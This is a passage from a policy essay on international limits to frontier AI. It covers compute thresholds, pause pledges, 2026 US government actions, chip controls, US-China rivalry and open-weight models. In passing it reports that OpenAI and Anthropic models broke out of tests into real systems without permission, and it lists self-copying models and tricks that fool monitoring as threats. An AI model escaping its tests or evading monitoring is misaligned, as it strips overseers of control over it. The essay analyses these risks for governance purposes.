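Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Their draft limits computation instead, roughly as some fishing rules limit days at sea instead of the catch. Boats under those rules find ways to catch more fish per day, and AI developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation, but the developers' gains are far larger. Peter Barnett, who also worked on the draft, reports estimates in *The Closing Window* that this efficiency improves threefold to sixtyfold a year (Barnett, 2026).

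Developers need not report a training run that uses less than a hundredth of the banned amount of computation. Once training methods become a hundred times more efficient, a developer would not have to report training a model that today requires a banned run.

| Yearly gain | Time to double | Time to improve a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing power, 3% | 23 years | 156 years |
| AI training, 3 times | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
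| AI training, 10 times | 3.6 months | 2 years |
| AI training, 60 times | 2 months | 1.1 years |

Even at the slowest rate, regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to hold capability steady. The draft is a year old, and if methods have improved threefold since then, a training run at the limit would now produce a model about as good as the one DeepSeek trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

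Fishing regulators can limit the catch itself. AI regulators could test a finished model, but by then the developer has it and can copy it. The largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

That is why Scher and colleagues would restrict the research, much as fishing regulators might ban better nets and sonar. They call this "normally a bad idea" but see no other way. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, few enough for inspectors to interview. A ban would presumably slow the rates in the table, which come from years when companies spent heavily on better methods. But one discovery can matter a lot. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

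AI systems might also do the banned research themselves. The draft lets people keep running existing models on the assumption, made in August 2025, that those models could not do much to advance superintelligence. But a system that can refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis may also be able to find better training methods, so a treaty signed now might have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

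### How governments could lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments could still limit AI if they later decided to, a narrower question than whether they should. He lists 15 developments that would make a limit harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; a new kind of AI that needs far less computation; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can copy itself and run without people |
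| Difficult | Chips too scattered to trace; chip factories in many countries; training spread over many small sites; failed research bans; an economy that depends on AI; new AI powers, or a war between the United States and China |
| Possible | Tricks that fool the monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal to admit inspectors; unwillingness to punish cheats |

These ratings are Barnett's judgments, and another analyst might change several of them. The most important argument behind them is that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but a handful can run the finished model. So once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch even very small groups of chips.

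This conflicts with Bostrom's advice to move quickly and pause late, when developers have a working system to test. By Barnett's reasoning, rivals would lose the ability to check one another at about that point. Both could be right if one developer were far ahead and guarded its model well, because it could then pause without needing others to do the same.

Nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, so Barnett recommends steps that governments could take now with little sacrifice. They could require new chips to report their location, and favour renting out computing time over selling chips to many small buyers. They could also keep chip-making equipment in few countries and make AI companies report dangerous capabilities. These measures would not stop anyone from building a stronger model. Like the ban on fishing in the central Arctic, they would require little sacrifice because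 governments would adopt them early.

### Promises to pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Like Berg's 1974 letter, it asked for a short delay, but Berg's co-signers included the people most likely to do the experiments. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the 2023 letter, and none of those companies announced a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023). Two months after the letter, he signed a 22-word statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and did not mention pausing.

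In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and when the public strongly supports it. Like the scientists who oppose mirror life, the signers put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The institute lists more than 130,000 signatures. They include those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies current AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% wanted work on superhuman AI either suspended until proven safe or banned outright. Because the institute campaigns for such a ban, its survey is weaker evidence than one by a neutral pollster. The survey also did not measure what people would give up for a suspension or ban.

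In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and critics raised that decision again before the company sold shares to the public, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'*. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which those critics signed in November, says the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic says it has some of the industry's strongest safeguards and a policy on when to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

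In June Anthropic proposed that all developers suspend work on the most advanced AI together, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that most observers think Anthropic's condition is nearly impossible to meet soon. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

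Barrett's theory predicts this pattern, in which a company will hold back only if its rivals do. The companies also risk little by offering to stop on a condition that nobody expects to be met. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, according to Fortune (2026).

### What governments have limited so far

The US government has shown that it can stop a company from selling a model. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered a voluntary system that would give officials access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*). The Commerce Department's order barred foreigners from using Claude Fable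 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026).

The withdrawal lasted 19 days. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes it to Amazon's report of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It calls the withdrawal arbitrary because officials had no agreed test of when a model is too dangerous. Later that month, under government pressure, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers whom officials had vetted. In August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary system but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the system voluntary "in name only".

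These events are good evidence that a government can quickly enforce a limit on its own companies, even without a new law. But officials restricted who could use certain models, not how capable a model anyone could build, so we can learn little from them about a limit on capability.

Chip controls come closer to a limit that can be measured and enforced, since chips determine how much computation a country has. The Nvidia H200 is the most advanced chip that China may buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

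Barnett recommends that countries rent computing power in large, visible data centres so that fewer chips are scattered around the world. The new rule works against this, because a Chinese company that can no longer rent has more reason to smuggle chips or buy Chinese ones. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

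### Six conditions, checked against AI

The older limits held in circumstances that AI shares only in part.

| Condition | An older case | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity that inspectors can count | Tons of sulphur dioxide | Partial |
| Few producers | CFC makers | Present for chips, but weakening |
| A penalty for outsiders | Trade bans on CFCs | Partial |
| A substitute | Low-sulphur coal | Partial |
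| Visible harm | The ozone hole | Partial |
| Gain for those limited | Lobstermen on Monhegan | Mostly absent |

Inspectors can count chips and operations, but what they want to limit is capability. Better engineering lets the same 10²⁴ operations train a more capable model each year, whereas a ton of sulphur dioxide does about as much harm as it did a decade earlier.

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms make most of the specialized memory the chips need. A few governments could therefore track nearly all new chips. Tracking will become harder if China builds its own supply chain.

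Under the draft treaty, countries that did not join could not buy AI chips. American controls on chip sales to China show that such a penalty is practical. But the United States imposed them because China is a rival, and China cannot end them by agreeing to a limit on AI. By contrast, any country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade bans by joining the treaty.

Existing models and specialised systems would cover most current uses of AI, but they would not replace the stronger systems that companies and armies hope to have next. CFC users lost much less because the substitutes did the same job.

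In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of tests and entered real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to another Fortune report (2026). People could see those harms, but they would get no such warning of the extinction that Scher and colleagues fear, and experts disagree about how likely extinction is. In a 2023 survey, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

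A limit would take future sales from companies whose investors expect stronger models. The leading companies might gain something, because they could keep selling models that newcomers were no longer allowed to match, much as American processors benefited from the Bering Sea cap. But if that gain were worth the lost sales, one would expect a leading company to have asked for a limit as low as the draft's, and none has.

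The United States could expect large benefits from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, but limiting AI alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

The two governments that would have to run the treaty are competing to lead in AI. After the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that even the modest American limits of June threatened to slow innovation and help Chinese rivals. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules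 as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

China would also have a reason to distrust the terms of a limit on AI. In 1946 the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, and one explanation is that it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance (Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 studies). A freeze on AI would similarly leave China behind. On this account, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted fewer nuclear states.

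Supporters of a limit reply that rivals can still reach an agreement if both fear disaster enough. An invented example shows how much depends on that fear. Suppose the first of two countries to build superintelligence gains 10 if it is safe, and both lose 100 if it is not. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The risk of disaster is the same whether one country races or both do.

| What the two countries do | Average result for one country if the risk is 5% | If the risk is 10% |
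|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 4.5 | −1 |
| Both race | −0.25 | −5.5 |
| Only its rival races | −5 | −10 |

If the country estimates the risk at 5%, it does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both countries then race and end up worse off than if neither had, as in the ten-country game. If it estimates the risk at 10%, it does better by holding back as long as its rival does too. Good inspection would then be enough to sustain an agreement, whereas at 5% a penalty greater than 4.5 would also be needed.

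The real payoffs are unknown, and a government that values the prize more would need to see a higher risk before it held back. The example still shows why Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, and why inspection alone will not persuade leaders who think the danger is small.

In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The name overstates the agreement, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The pledge does not require either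 country to build less capable AI.

A government that rejects a treaty still has to deal with its rivals' projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a halt with a national race for dominance, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's most advanced projects. It rates the halt safest but difficult to implement. The safety rating is unsurprising, since Barnett and Scher also helped write the draft treaty proposing a halt. The standoff needs less cooperation, but countries would still have to know how far their rivals had got, so secrecy would still be a problem.

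### Secret projects

Each government would suspect the other of hiding chips. Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s from their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether groups of 1,000 could be found and think groups below 100 may be very hard to find. By their figures, 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned amount of training, so 100 chips would need about four months. A country could therefore break the limit with so few chips that inspectors might never find them.

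One such run would matter little at first, because the ban's limit is meant to be safe with 2025 methods. It would matter more each year if researchers working in secret also improved the methods. Air samples exposed illegal CFC-11 production, but computation leaves no trace in the atmosphere, so inspectors would depend on chip sales records, informers and interviews with researchers.

Military sites are harder still, because a government may refuse to let rivals inspect them even if it has nothing to hide. A government that expects a ban may also stockpile chips beforehand. Barnett answers that the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. But those inspectors were counting large objects, and an AI model is harder to track because it can be copied to a disk and carried out of the building.

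Governments have sometimes dealt with this problem by limiting only what they could check. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space but left out underground tests, which were difficult to detect. A first AI agreement might similarly cover only the largest data centres, where cheating would be easiest to spot. But better algorithms would make the smaller projects it left out more capable every year.

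### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run and modify the models. The developers then lose control of those models, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Governments can still restrict other things, but they cannot recall the files. American officials may also struggle to prevent publication, because recent Supreme Court rulings leave them only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, according to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*.

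Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using models already in circulation. They would ban only large-scale further training, which needs many chips. To the claim that open models make any limit futile, they reasonably reply that developers need large data centres to train those models too, so a limit on training would stop the next generation before anyone could publish it.

That reply works only if the models already published are safe enough to leave in circulation. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the 10²⁴ mark by mid-2025, and a treaty could not take back any whose weights were public. A limit that began in 2027 would leave people with whatever models they had already downloaded.
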